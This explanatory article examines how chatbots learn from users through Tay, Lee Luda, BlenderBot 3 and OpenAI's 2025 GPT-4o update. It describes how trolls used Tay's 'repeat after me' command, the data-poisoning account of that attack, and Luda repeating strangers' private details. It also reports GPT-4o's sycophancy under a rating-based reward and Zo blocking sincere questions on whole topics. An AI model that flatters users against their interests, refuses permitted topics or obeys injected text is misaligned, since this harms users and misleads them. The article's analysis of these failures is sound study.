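# How chatbots learn from live users, from Tay to feedback-trained assistants

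## How can a chatbot learn from the people who use it?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Developers of the earliest ones wrote rules for the replies by hand. Later systems, as the survey *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) describes, draw instead on large collections of data, mainly records of how people talk. Users produce such records every day in their conversations with chatbots, which show what people ask and how they phrase it. A company can also collect users' opinions by putting a thumbs-up button under each answer. Meta lists people's interactions with its AI features among the data it uses to develop AI, and Microsoft trains models on consumer data from its Copilot assistant unless the user opts out.

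In four cases from the past decade, developers took different things from ordinary people and used different methods to build them into their chatbots. Microsoft put its chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and took it offline within days because of its offensive posts. In December 2020 Scatter Lab, a South Korean start-up, released Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, and its answers included other people's personal details. Meta opened its research chatbot BlenderBot 3 to the American public in August 2022 and described a retrained successor in 2023. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind its assistant ChatGPT, because the new version flattered users.

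The central part of a chatbot is the model, which produces or selects the text. A modern language model is a very large formula whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. The largest version of BlenderBot 3 has about 175 billion weights (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, *BlenderBot 3*, 2022). Training adjusts the weights to bring the output closer to a target. Users can influence a chatbot's answers in five ways, three of which require no training.

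### Influence without training

The simplest way for a chatbot to learn from a user is through the text of the current conversation. With each new message, the software gives the model the conversation so far, and the model continues it. Someone who mentions at the start that she is vegetarian can therefore get meatless recipes twenty lines later. This doesn't change the model's weights or its answers to other users. The effect ends with the conversation, or earlier if the conversation becomes too long for the model to take in at once (the limit is 2,048 tokens, or word fragments, in the larger versions of BlenderBot 3).

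Other people may still see what a user makes a chatbot say. Walker (2016) reported in the magazine *Reason* that Tay would repeat any words a user gave it after the phrase "repeat after me". On Twitter, this command put a stranger's words into a public post from Microsoft's account, an embarrassment that a private chat would have avoided.

A chatbot can save memories that outlast a conversation. BlenderBot 3 wrote and stored short summaries of what the user had said, and could retrieve one before a later reply. In an example from Shuster and colleagues, a user confirms that her cat is black, and the system saves the note "I have a black cat." ChatGPT's memory works on the same principle at a larger scale. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how it has changed since April 2024, when the system saved single notes and relied on strong cues such as an explicit request. In the 2026 version, a background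 process goes through past chats and keeps a summary up to date. The software adds the memory to the model's input as text. This does not change the model's weights, and one person's notes do not personalise another person's answers.

According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models when the relevant setting is on. A remark saved to a user's account can then also end up in training data.

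Fortune (2016) reported at Tay's launch that the chatbot would record conversations in order to tailor its speech to specific people. According to CIO's *Meet Tay, Microsoft's new AI chat bot*, it would track details such as a user's nickname, gender, favourite food, ZIP code and relationship status. A profile like this need not change how the chatbot talks to anyone else.

The third route is a stored database of responses. Some chatbots pick many of their replies from a stock of existing sentences. Microsoft's Chinese chatbot XiaoIce, which came before Tay, combined this method with others, and *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018) sets out the procedure:

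1. One component searches a database of messages paired with replies. Another retrieves up to 400 sentences from a database of public lectures and news quotations, and a neural network composes up to 20 further candidates.
2. A ranking program scores the candidates, among other things for how well they suit the conversation and XiaoIce's persona.
3. The system picks one at random from those above a set score.

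When a chatbot selects its replies from a database of stored messages, adding a sentence to the database can change the answers everyone gets without changing the model's weights. This method matters for privacy because a reply may be, word for word, something a real person once wrote. South Korea's data protection regulator found that the chatbot Lee Luda selected its replies from a database of 100 million messages written by women in their twenties, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*. The women had written the messages to friends and partners on the messaging app KakaoTalk, and Scatter Lab, Luda's developer, had obtained them through two of its other apps. Kim (2021), in *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data*, reported that app users' names, addresses and bank account numbers appeared in Luda's answers.

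### Training on words and on judgements

Imitation means training a model to produce text like what people wrote. The developer takes a message and a person's reply to it, then adjusts the model's weights to make that reply more likely. After many examples, the model picks up people's vocabulary and manners, which then appear in its replies to everyone who uses the new version. Chatbots that select ready-made replies can also use a model trained on messages. By the regulator's count, Scatter Lab trained the model behind Luda on about 9.4 billion KakaoTalk messages from 600,000 people. Some people's words may therefore have entered the system twice, as training material and as ready-made replies.

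Users are not always good examples for a chatbot to copy. Shuster and colleagues point out that imitation suits conversations in which both sides play much the same role. When two people chat about films, they make similar kinds of remarks, so a chatbot can imitate either of them. But copying a user's request for a letter would not teach an assistant to write one.

Imitation also reproduces whatever is bad in the data, and somebody may have put it there on purpose. The US standards institute NIST describes poisoning attacks as the introduction of corrupted data during training. In its example, an attacker slips many instances of inappropriate language into conversation records, and the chatbot then uses such language with customers. Researchers call people who use a chatbot for their own purposes organic users, to distinguish them from paid raters. Organic users can be hostile or sincere.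 A hostile user, called a "troll" in some papers, is anyone who tries to make a system learn or say something bad. Sincere users have no such aim, and their ratings express real likes and dislikes.

The fifth route is training on ratings, which uses people's judgements of answers rather than their words. A thumbs-up records that an answer pleased someone, but not whether it was true or what a better answer would have looked like. Users of BlenderBot 3 could add a reason to a thumbs-down, such as that the reply was off topic or made no sense. Developers can also infer judgements from users' behaviour. Microsoft used its logs to grade XiaoIce's comments on pictures by how often users followed up on them.

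Developers of present-day assistants use the ratings during post-training. A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing, and at that stage it may continue a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two steps in the company's post-training. The developers first train the model on ideal responses from humans or existing models. They then run reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, and the training system scores them and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

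That score is the reward signal. OpenAI combines several signals, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weight shapes the model's eventual behaviour. People cannot read and score every response in a long training run, so developers often train a second model, called the reward model, on a sample of human judgements to predict how people would rate a new answer. Xu, Ju and colleagues built one for BlenderBot 3x, the successor to BlenderBot 3, using feedback from users and the verdicts of paid crowdworkers (*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, 2023).

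A reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings measures approval, and people sometimes approve of answers that do them no good. Sycophancy is agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. According to OpenAI, as well as flattering users, the April 2025 version of GPT-4o validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had introduced these ratings as an additional reward signal, and OpenAI thinks this probably contributed to the sycophancy, along with other changes.

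Training on ratings changes the model's weights, so some users' ratings affect the answers everyone gets. The raters may well be a minority. In the period Xu and colleagues analysed, 31% of BlenderBot 3's users gave at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

### When a change reaches other users

In real-time learning, a chatbot's weights or stored responses change during live use, and the changes can reach users before anyone has reviewed them. In batch training, the developer collects data over a period and trains a new version on it, which leaves time for testing before release. A user's thumbs-up has no effect until that version is released. Conversation text and saved memory can affect replies immediately, but this is not real-time learning in this sense because neither the weights nor the stored responses change.

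The field's vocabulary can mislead. Shuster and colleagues use "continually" in the title of their report, but they explain in a footnote that they train the model in successive large batches and that "the model is not updated online".

Batch training lets developers test a model before releasing it, but the tests can miss faults. OpenAI tested its GPT-4o update with automated tests, trials by its own experts and an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their behaviour with that of the rest. Some of the experts felt that the model was slightly off, but the test results looked good and OpenAI released the update. The tests had missed the model's sycophancy, which none of them specifically tracked.

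Tay is the only one of the four systems that may have learned in real time. The evidence comes mainly from Microsoft's public statements. The company promoted Tay as getting smarter the more people chatted with it, and when the offensive posts appeared, it explained, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" (Fortune, 2016). Walker also treats learning from interactions as separate from the repeat command. But none of these statements explains what Tay stored, whether its weights changed, or how soon one user's message could affect a reply to another.

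Other remarks from Microsoft fit slower learning at least as well as real-time learning. A spokeswoman told CNN (2016) that whatever Tay learned would "inform future products". Tay's web page, quoted in OnMSFT's *Microsoft Research and Bing release Tay.ai, a Twitter chat bot*, named anonymised public data as Tay's primary data source and said the team had cleaned and filtered it. Microsoft's apology, *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), blames a coordinated attack that exploited a "vulnerability", which it does not identify. Real-time learning remains possible, but nobody outside the company can confirm it from these statements.

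### The four cases side by side

"Undocumented" in the table marks points that the accounts in the last column leave open.

| Case | What the developer took from people | Did they know? | When did the system change? | Who checked the change? | What failed? | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay (2016) | Words: anonymised public text. Microsoft also recorded users' chats, but their part in Tay's replies to others is undocumented | Launch publicity told users about the recording. What the writers of the public text knew is undocumented | Undocumented; possibly during live use | Microsoft filtered and tested before launch. Any review of changes during live use is undocumented | Offensive posts within 24 hours | Microsoft, Fortune, OnMSFT |
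| Lee Luda (2020–21) | Words: private KakaoTalk messages | No valid consent. The terms of the source apps mentioned only "new service development" | During development, with messages from other apps; learning from live chats with Luda is undocumented | Undocumented. The regulator found no effort to delete or encrypt personal details before training | Personal details and discriminatory language in answers | Future of Privacy Forum, Kim |
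| BlenderBot 3 (2022–23) | Words and judgements | Yes. Adult users in the US accepted terms that allowed the release of selected conversations for research | In batches, which led to BlenderBot 3x | Meta's researchers, with crowdworkers as judges of quality | No failure from real-time learning. About 30% of participants had adversarial or toxic conversations, which complicated training | Shuster and colleagues, Xu and colleagues |
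| GPT-4o update (2025) | Judgements: thumbs-up and thumbs-down, as one of several changes | They knew that they were giving a rating. Their knowledge of this particular use is undocumented | With the release of a new version on 24–25 April | OpenAI, through automated tests, expert trials and an A/B test, but no specific release test for sycophancy | Sycophantic answers. OpenAI began a full rollback on 28 April | OpenAI |

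## What happened to Tay, and what did it learn?

Microsoft released Tay to the American public on 23 March 2016. People could talk to it on Twitter, Snapchat, GroupMe and Kik, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Gives Social AI Chatbots Another Try With Zo* (2016), and the company gave it the persona of a woman aged 18 to 24. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016), a study of how Twitter users treated Tay, lists jokes, horoscopes, games and comments on selfies among its features, and notes that part of its training material came from improvisational comedians.

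Microsoft called Tay an experiment in "conversational understanding". According to Walker, a developer told BuzzFeed on launch day that talking to Tay made it smarter "in terms of how she can speak to you". A profile of each user would have been enough to do this. For strangers to change what Tay said to other users, it would have had to use what it learned from one person in its conversations with everyone else.

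### Sixteen hours on Twitter

IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) recounts that within hours of Tay's launch, someone posted a link to its account on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and urged others to flood the chatbot with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic messages. Users exploited the "repeat after me" command, and Tay's account filled with praise of Hitler and abuse of feminists. Just past midnight, Tay signed off with a tweet about needing sleep. Microsoft spent the morning deleting many of the worst posts.

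Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets according to The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), more than 95,000 according to IEEE Spectrum, and more than 93,000 according to Neff and Nagy. Microsoft's deletions may explain the gap, since later counts would have been lower. Ethics Unwrapped's *Tay’s Trespasses* (2025), a case study from the University of Texas, puts the time online at less than 16 hours, which fits a first tweet in the morning and a sign-off around midnight. Tay therefore averaged about 100 tweets a minute.

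Microsoft's account of the cause shifted over the next two days. In its first statement, the company described the tweets as a by-product of learning. In another, it blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills" (quoted from the press in Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, 2017, *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*). On 25 March Peter Lee apologised on the company's behalf. He wrote that a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited a vulnerability, and he took full responsibility for Microsoft's failure to foresee the possibility. He added that Tay would return only when the company was confident that it could better anticipate malicious intent.

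Tay returned five days later. Microsoft told CNBC that it had inadvertently put the chatbot back online during testing. Fortune (2016) reported that Tay posted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, swamping the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. The account went private, and Microsoft never reopened Tay to the public. This second failure looks like an ordinary software fault that had little to do with what users had taught the chatbot.

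### Where did the offensive tweets come from?

Tay could have produced an offensive tweet in three ways. A user could have dictated it, Tay could have reused a phrase it had picked up from a user earlier in the day, or the reply could have come from material Microsoft had put into the system before launch. All three may have happened, but only reusing one user's phrases in replies to others would count as learning from live users.

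The best-supported explanation is dictation, in which users told Tay to repeat what they typed. The Verge searched through Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies of users' words. In flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*, Davi Ottenheimer writes that he analysed tens of thousands of tweets and that dictation was "almost always" the cause. But he gives no tally and describes the sample he posted as small and non-random, so the claim rests on his word. He adds that users took screenshots of Tay's tweets without the commands that had produced them, which made the sentences look like Tay's own. A screenshot without the rest of the thread is therefore poor evidence of what Tay had learned.

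The origin of the command is less clear. Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, proposed in *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016) that Microsoft had taken it from ALICE, an open-source chatbot that runs on hand-written rules. He found "repeat after me" in one set of ALICE rules, but the version of ALICE he tried answered that phrase with three dots and repeated text only after "repeat this". The test shows that older chatbots had similar commands, but not that Tay used ALICE. Wherever the command came from, Tay could use it to copy text without learning anything.

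The evidence that Tay reused users' phrases is weaker, although this is the version of the story most people know. In an example from Ethics Unwrapped, a user told Tay that Jews had probably carried out the 9/11 attacks, and Tay soon tweeted the same claim without the "probably". The changed wording suggests that the user hadn't dictated the tweet. But it doesn't show that Tay had stored the message and used it on someone else, because a chatbot can draw on the current conversation without storing anything. The conspiracy theory was also far older than Tay and could have been in its training data.

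MITRE, an American research organisation, lists the incident as data poisoning in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. According to PromptRiskDB's copy of the entry, the attackers used "repeat after me" to skew Tay's dataset towards offensive language, which Tay then repeated unprompted to innocent users. Ottenheimer and Thomas disagree. They hold that the command simply copied text.

IEEE Spectrum supports the poisoning account and cites the best-known tweet that nobody had dictated to Tay. Asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied, "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism." But the article does not trace any part of this sentence to a message from a troll. Showing that Tay had learned from its attackers would require a phrase that was absent from the earlier data, that a user introduced on 23 March, and that Tay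 later used in a reply to somebody else. No published analysis seems to contain one.

The blogger Smerity argues in *TayAndYou* that Tay's data was toxic before the bot was released. He shows that one of Tay's witty replies duplicated a tweet from a month earlier, and he says that most of the replies that drew attention, clever or offensive, were near-exact repeats of old material. He suspects overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and repeats them. Another possibility is that Tay picked some replies from a stock of old tweets, much as XiaoIce picks from its databases, in which case word-for-word copies would be normal. Smerity thinks Tay may have learned nothing while it was live, but he admits that he is speculating about the model.

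Two other observations fit his account. A writer for MIT Technology Review did little more than doubt Tay's ability to summarise an encyclopedia entry, and Tay replied with a sexually violent remark about the singer Taylor Swift. Tay also contradicted itself in tweets found by The Verge, some calling feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" and another reading "i love feminism now". A system that draws on the tweets of thousands of strangers would produce this mixture, but so would one that was learning from admirers and trolls at the same time, so neither observation settles the matter.

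Microsoft does not appear to have ever published how Tay learned, and Tay has no counterpart to the 2018 paper on XiaoIce's design. Neff and Nagy come closest to describing the mechanism. Drawing on an article by the head of the XiaoIce team, they write that both chatbots could store and search "conversation scenarios" and use them to rank possible answers. If Tay added live conversations to that store without review, it was learning in real time. But the article is about XiaoIce and does not establish that Tay's store grew on 23 March.

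Other descriptions are no more definitive. MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) states that the designers built Tay to incorporate users' text into its responses, but this is a journalist's summary, not a technical specification. The phrase "Tay Poisoning" also appears on the *Case Studies Page* of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a catalogue of attacks that Microsoft has recommended to security analysts, but the name alone does not explain the mechanism.

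### Why testing missed the attack

Lee wrote that his team had "planned and implemented a lot of filtering" before launch, run extensive user studies with diverse groups, and stress-tested Tay under a variety of conditions. He attributed the failure to an oversight about this specific attack. He did not describe the filters, but outsiders could see signs of them. Thomas, for example, mentions a rule for Gamergate, the online harassment campaign against women in the video game industry.

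A rule of this kind works when the designers have thought of the topic. A command that copies text will post anything, including insults that nobody put on a list, unless the software checks the text before publishing it. According to MIT Technology Review, the AI commentator Azeem Azhar thought Tay should have refused to respond to words such as "Holocaust" and "genocide". This would have stopped some of the worst tweets, whether or not users had dictated them, but it would not have caught every respelling or every insult made of ordinary words.

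User studies have a different weakness, which is that participants usually try the product more or less as intended and don't share ways to break it. On 4chan, one person who found a trick could pass it to everyone else in minutes. The number of tweets mattered too. If only one reply in a thousand had been offensive, a tester who exchanged 200 messages with Tay would probably have seen none, while 96,000 tweets would have contained about 96.

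Microsoft could still have blocked the offensive tweets before they were posted. Miller and colleagues regard human monitoring during the first 24 hours as the minimum of professional conduct, and they argue that it would have kept every offensive tweet from the public. The attackers would then have had no audience and no sign that they were succeeding. Monitoring would have achieved this only if someone had read each tweet before it was posted. At 100 tweets a minute and five seconds a tweet, that would have taken about nine people at a time, and more at busy hours. Replies would have been slower, but a company of Microsoft's size could have afforded the staff.

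### XiaoIce and Zo

Microsoft had reason to expect Tay to do better, because its chatbot XiaoIce had been running in China since 2014. In his apology, Lee said some 40 million people were using XiaoIce there, and he presented Tay as a test of whether such a chatbot would do as well in a very different culture. Neff and Nagy give a lower figure of 20 million registered users, with more than 10 billion conversations. By either count, XiaoIce had been used far more than Tay was in its single day.

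Microsoft based Tay on XiaoIce, so the technology alone cannot explain why the two chatbots fared so differently. If the head of the XiaoIce team was right that his chatbot had entered "a self-learning and self-growing loop", learning from users cannot explain the difference either. He did not say what went into the loop or who checked it, so XiaoIce may have learned under controls that Tay lacked.

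Privacy is a more promising explanation, since much of XiaoIce's traffic ran through the messaging service WeChat, out of public view, although XiaoIce was also on Sina Weibo, a public platform much like Twitter. Chinese controls on political speech may also have kept some of the kind of material that led to Tay's shutdown out of XiaoIce's data and discouraged users from provoking it. The two chatbots also differed in language, training data and age, and no study has separated these factors. Lee's emphasis on culture is therefore a guess, and it suits Microsoft because it draws attention away from the command the company had left in Tay.

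Tay's successor, Zo, provides a little more evidence because Microsoft also offered it to American users. Zo appeared in December 2016, at first on only one messaging app (Fortune, 2016). Microsoft also restricted the topics it would discuss. According to IEEE Spectrum, Zo shut down conversations about politics and religion, and if a user kept pressing, it left with a line such as "im better than u bye".

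These limits blocked sincere questions as well as attempts to bait the chatbot. The Hustle's *Why, though?* reports that Zo would not discuss the Middle East even with a user who said they lived there. By contrast, the algorithms that researchers later built to filter out hostile users try to distinguish them from other users. Zo stayed active until 2019, so an American audience alone did not doom this kind of chatbot. But Microsoft had changed both the setting and the permitted topics, and Zo's survival cannot show which change mattered more.

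### Was the failure foreseeable?

Miller and colleagues argue that it was. They start with what they call learning software, which is any program that changes itself in response to its interactions. Ordinary software has code that is fixed on the day of release, and some group of people understands it well enough to trace an error to its cause and repair it. Learning software keeps changing after release, and if it contains a neural network, even its developers may be unable to tell which part of it produced a given remark. Tests before launch therefore examine a version of the program that will have changed within a few hours.

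In their view, Microsoft therefore needed only to expect that Tay would do something unpredicted and to limit the damage in advance, without having to predict this particular attack. They had warned about such systems in 2008, and in 2011 they wrote that they would prefer artificial agents to be "boringly predictable". They say that not knowing how a program will behave does not excuse whoever releases it.

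They ask developers to do a system's early learning in a controlled setting, with people who have agreed to take part. Before release, a board like those that review university experiments on people should examine the system. Developers should also be open about what they do not know, and should test and filter more, over a longer period, than they would for other software. The paper's example of a safer design is Candid, a social media app whose learning software judged users' posts but generated none of its own.

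Other evidence of how people treat chatbots was available in 2016. Neff and Nagy cite a 2001 study in which people tended to dominate and be rude to computer agents, and a later one in which users regularly swore at chatbots. IEEE Spectrum reports that the game developer Zoë Quinn, a frequent target of online abuse, said at the time that designers had failed if they had not asked how someone could use their product to hurt people.

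The argument by Miller and colleagues is weakest where it assumes that Tay was changing as it ran. If most of the offensive tweets came from a copying command and from old tweets in the data, then the faults were present at launch and ordinary testing could have found them. Thomas takes this view and blames poor quality control. Microsoft would be no less responsible, and arguably more so, because the misuse of a command that posts any text a stranger supplies is easier to foresee than the behaviour of a neural network. But Tay would then be a poor example of the special dangers of learning software.

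In Microsoft's apology, published a year before Miller and colleagues' paper, Lee argued that developers of AI have to refine it with many people, often in public, and should enter each public forum with great caution. Tay's history partly supports him, since Microsoft's own studies had missed what Twitter users found in an afternoon. Miller and colleagues would allow a public release, but later, on a small scale and with warnings to users. They disagree with Lee about the conditions of a public trial, and his argument does little to defend the conditions Microsoft chose. The company might have found the same command without making the results public if it had asked volunteers to attack Tay on an account that only they could see.

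## How did private messages end up in Lee Luda's answers?

Scatter Lab built Lee Luda from KakaoTalk messages that people had sent to their partners and friends. Unlike volunteers who attack a chatbot on a closed account, these people did not know that their words would reach one. Most of Luda's learning took place before it opened to the public. A regulator has traced Luda's sources, while Tay's remain in dispute.

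### From dating apps to a database

Scatter Lab collected the messages through two apps that analysed relationships, Science of Love and Text At. Science of Love users submitted excerpts from their KakaoTalk conversations and received dating advice, as Kim describes. According to *south korean tech company pays mind boggling fine*, a blog post by the consultancy Tsaaro, people worried about a partner's feelings could pay about US$4.50 to upload their chats and find out how much the partner loved them. The app had 2.3 million downloads in South Korea.

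A couple's chat history is also good material for a chatbot, because it shows what one person wrote and how another replied. Scatter Lab knew this and advertised that the app had gathered 10 billion pieces of KakaoTalk conversation for its AI technology. Kyuhong Park, a partner at the law firm Shin & Kim, summarises the regulator's findings on what the company did with them. From February 2020 to January 2021, according to Park (2021), in *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service’s Violation of the PIPA*, Scatter Lab used the messages to develop and run Luda in two ways:

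1. It trained the model on some 9.4 billion sentences, an average of more than 15,000 for each of the 600,000 users. Many people must therefore have uploaded long stretches of their private lives rather than a few puzzling lines.
2. It built the response database from the sentences of women in their twenties. To answer a user, Luda selected one of them.

The findings, as Park reports them, do not cover how Luda chose among 100 million candidate replies. The trained model presumably made the choice, since it had learned from billions of exchanges which replies tend to follow which messages. Luda sounded like a young woman texting because its replies were messages that young women had written.

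After its release in December 2020, Luda attracted more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger in less than a month, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

### Slurs, addresses and a leak on GitHub

In early January 2021, people complained that Luda used racist, homophobic and ableist language. A chatbot of this design can do so even if no user teaches it a slur after launch. People write things to a partner that they would never say in public, and some of those remarks are prejudiced. If a user asks Luda what it thinks of a minority, the selection program may choose a stranger's contemptuous remark because it fits the question well, unless the developer has removed such remarks or trained the program to avoid them. A joke that two people understood can also become an insult when a chatbot sends it to someone else.

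Personal details could reach users by the same route. Kim reported that Luda gave out names, addresses and bank details, and Kang reported in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins* that it also gave out phone numbers ("Iruda" is another spelling of the chatbot's name). If a woman texted her boyfriend her account number so that he could pay her back for dinner, and the message ended up in the database, Luda could send it to a user who asked about money.

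Scatter Lab said there was no risk of a leak, according to Koo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*, because its database held only unconnected sentences with identifying details removed. The company also said the model had learned only patterns of conversation, which it stored as vectors, or lists of numbers.

This defence is weak. Splitting a conversation into sentences hides who was talking to whom, but a sentence that contains an address still reveals it. The point about vectors concerns the model, whereas Luda took its replies from the database, which had to contain readable sentences. The claim goes too far even for the model, because a neural network can memorise some of its training examples. The company's assurances are also hard to reconcile with the regulator's finding that it had left personal details in the training data.

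The company also leaked messages separately from the chatbot. From October 2019, more than a year before Luda's release, until January 2021, it kept 1,431 KakaoTalk sentences publicly available alongside AI models on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The sentences contained 22 first names and 34 names of districts or neighbourhoods, along with people's gender and their relationship to the person they were writing to.

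Scatter Lab explained that these files were samples from internal tests. In Cho's *Apology from 'Iruda' Developer After 5 Days of Controversy*, the company says they held 100 conversations with about 1,700 sentences, slightly more than the regulator counted, and admits that its automatic filter missed some real names. The regulator's count works out to about one name left in every 65 sentences. At that rate, a database of 100 million sentences would contain about 1.5 million names. The files are direct evidence that the company's filtering could fail, though the sample was small and may not have been typical, and a first name rarely identifies anyone by itself.

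Users' abuse of Luda was a separate problem from its prejudiced replies and the leaks. A hostile user could have drawn out the worst sentences in the database by sending messages that those sentences suited as replies. The user's own messages would have entered the database only if Scatter Lab added live conversations to it, and neither Park nor the Future of Privacy Forum reports that it did. Blocking hostile users might have prevented some of the ugliest exchanges, but a sincere user could still have received a stranger's address.

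### Why the users' consent was invalid

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission opened an investigation on 12 January 2021. On 28 April it found eight violations of the country's data protection law and imposed a total penalty of 103.3 million won, then about US$92,900. The Future of Privacy Forum describes this as the commission's first sanction against an AI company for indiscriminate processing of personal information. The commission's chairman, Yoon Jong-in, said that even the experts it consulted had disagreed.

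The central dispute was about three words. Scatter Lab had listed "new service development" in the privacy policies of Science of Love and Text At, and it treated logging in to either app as agreement. During the January controversy it maintained that this was legally sound. The commission disagreed for several reasons, which Park sets out:

- Users could not have guessed from such a general phrase that Scatter Lab would use their KakaoTalk messages to develop and run Luda.
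- Agreeing to the development of new services did not mean agreeing to one that might show their conversations to other people.
- The use limited people's control over their own information and exposed them to harm that they could not foresee.

The commission therefore concluded that Scatter Lab had used the messages beyond the purpose it had collected them for. Its second reason matters most for a chatbot like Luda. A person who uploads a chat for relationship advice expects software to analyse it, and perhaps the company to improve that software, but has no reason to expect a chatbot to repeat her sentences to a stranger.

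A clearer privacy policy would have solved only part of the problem, because a notice inside the app could reach only the people who used it. Kim points out that Scatter Lab did not obtain consent from the other person in each conversation. Someone who had never installed either app could have contributed thousands of sentences to Luda because a worried partner had uploaded their chat.

Jo lists further violations in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. Scatter Lab had processed information about people's sex lives without the separate consent the law requires. It had kept the data of users who had closed their accounts, and had not destroyed or set apart the data of users inactive for more than a year. It had also collected information from children under 14 without a guardian's consent. The Future of Privacy Forum puts the alleged number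 of children at over 200,000 and notes that the services did not check users' ages.

The GitHub files broke a separate rule on pseudonymised data, which is personal information with the identifying parts removed or replaced so that it no longer points to a particular person without additional information. Companies that share such data must not include details that could identify someone, and the commission judged that Scatter Lab had included some.

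Jo divides the total into a fine of 55.5 million won and a penalty of 47.8 million. The total comes to about 172 won, or 15 US cents, for each of the 600,000 users. The accompanying corrective orders may have mattered more to the company than the money.

Park is more sympathetic to companies in this position. Chat messages are unstructured data, with no fixed fields for names or phone numbers that a program could blank out. Developers often decide how to use such data long after collecting it, when asking everyone for consent again is difficult, so they are tempted to write a vague purpose into the original terms. Recent changes to Korean law offered an alternative by letting companies use pseudonymised data to develop new services. But Park thinks it is practically impossible to find every personal detail in free text, and hard for companies to tell how much they need to remove. He argues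 that the law should not punish companies for details they miss without intent or gross negligence, and he calls for legislation that spells out fair uses of data.

The difficulty of removing personal details from private messages does little to excuse Scatter Lab, which by the commission's account had not tried to clean its training data at all. If nobody can reliably remove those details, a developer should not build a product that repeats the messages word for word, as Luda did.

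### Destroying the data and suing over it

In its apology on the night of 13 January 2021, Scatter Lab offered to delete people's data only if they asked. Two days later, Koo reports, it promised to destroy Luda's whole database and its conversation model once the official investigations were over. This promise did not cover the much larger collection of messages from the two apps, and users still had to ask the company to delete theirs.

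Destroying the model was a serious step. A company can delete one woman's messages from a database, but a trained model doesn't store them as separate entries. Each training example slightly adjusts weights that all the other examples also adjust, so the surest way to remove her influence is to discard the model and train another without her messages.

Scatter Lab's promise to destroy the data alarmed some of the people it was meant to reassure. Quick destruction would protect their privacy, but they might need the data to prove in a claim for damages that it included their own messages. Kang reports that by the evening of 21 January, 286 people had applied to join a lawsuit against the company. They asked a court to preserve both the 100 million sentences and the original collection of about 10 billion. Koo reports only what the company planned, and later accounts of the lawsuit do not establish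 whether it carried out the plan.

The users won more than four years later, when the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled on 12 June 2025 that Scatter Lab had failed to obtain clear and meaningful consent, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*. The court rejected the company's arguments that it had pseudonymised the data sufficiently and that training a chatbot counted as "scientific research", which would have made consent unnecessary. The first argument resembled the legal route that Park had described in 2021, which a company could not use if it had left people identifiable.

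Lee (2025) reports in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* that the court awarded each affected user between 100,000 won (about US$73) and 400,000 won. Scatter Lab had appealed by mid-July 2025, so the judgment may not be final.

Even the lowest award is more than 500 times the regulator's penalty per user. The total depends on how many people sue. A group of 300 would receive between 30 million and 120 million won, roughly the size of the penalty. If all 600,000 users received the minimum, the company would owe 60 billion won. A risk on that scale gives developers a reason to be careful with users' words, apart from any concern about what a chatbot might say.

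### The second Luda

Scatter Lab brought Luda back in 2022. VESSL AI's *Scatter Lab* (2024), a promotional article by one of Scatter Lab's software suppliers, says Iruda 2.0 is built on the developer's own large language model, Pingpong-1. It reports more than 2 million downloads and over 900 million messages, so the scandal did not end public interest in the character.

If the new version writes all its replies with this model instead of selecting them, it no longer needs a store of strangers' messages, which removes the most direct way for those messages to leak. But the model could still repeat passages it has memorised, so the new Luda's safety depends on whose words Scatter Lab trained it on and whether those people had agreed.

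## Did BlenderBot 3 improve by learning from its public users?

The users of BlenderBot 3 knew that Meta wanted to learn from their conversations, unlike the people whose messages were used to build Luda. Meta did not update the model during live use, so the offensive replies that people reported in August 2022 came from the model as released. Some reporters mistakenly took Meta's aim to mean that the chatbot was learning as it talked. Popular Science made this mistake in the title of its article, *Meta’s new chatbot is already parroting users’ prejudice and misinformation*, and Verdict wrote that BlenderBot 3 and Tay had both learned from their interactions.

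Meta's wording encouraged the misunderstanding. In the launch post, Shuster and colleagues wrote that as more people interact with the model, "the more it learns from its experiences". They also presented Director, an algorithm that learns from good and bad examples, as part of the system, although according to their technical report the released version did not yet use it. According to a photo caption in *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022), Meta had opened the chatbot to the public so that it could learn from conversations. Meta did plan this, but no such learning took place that weekend.

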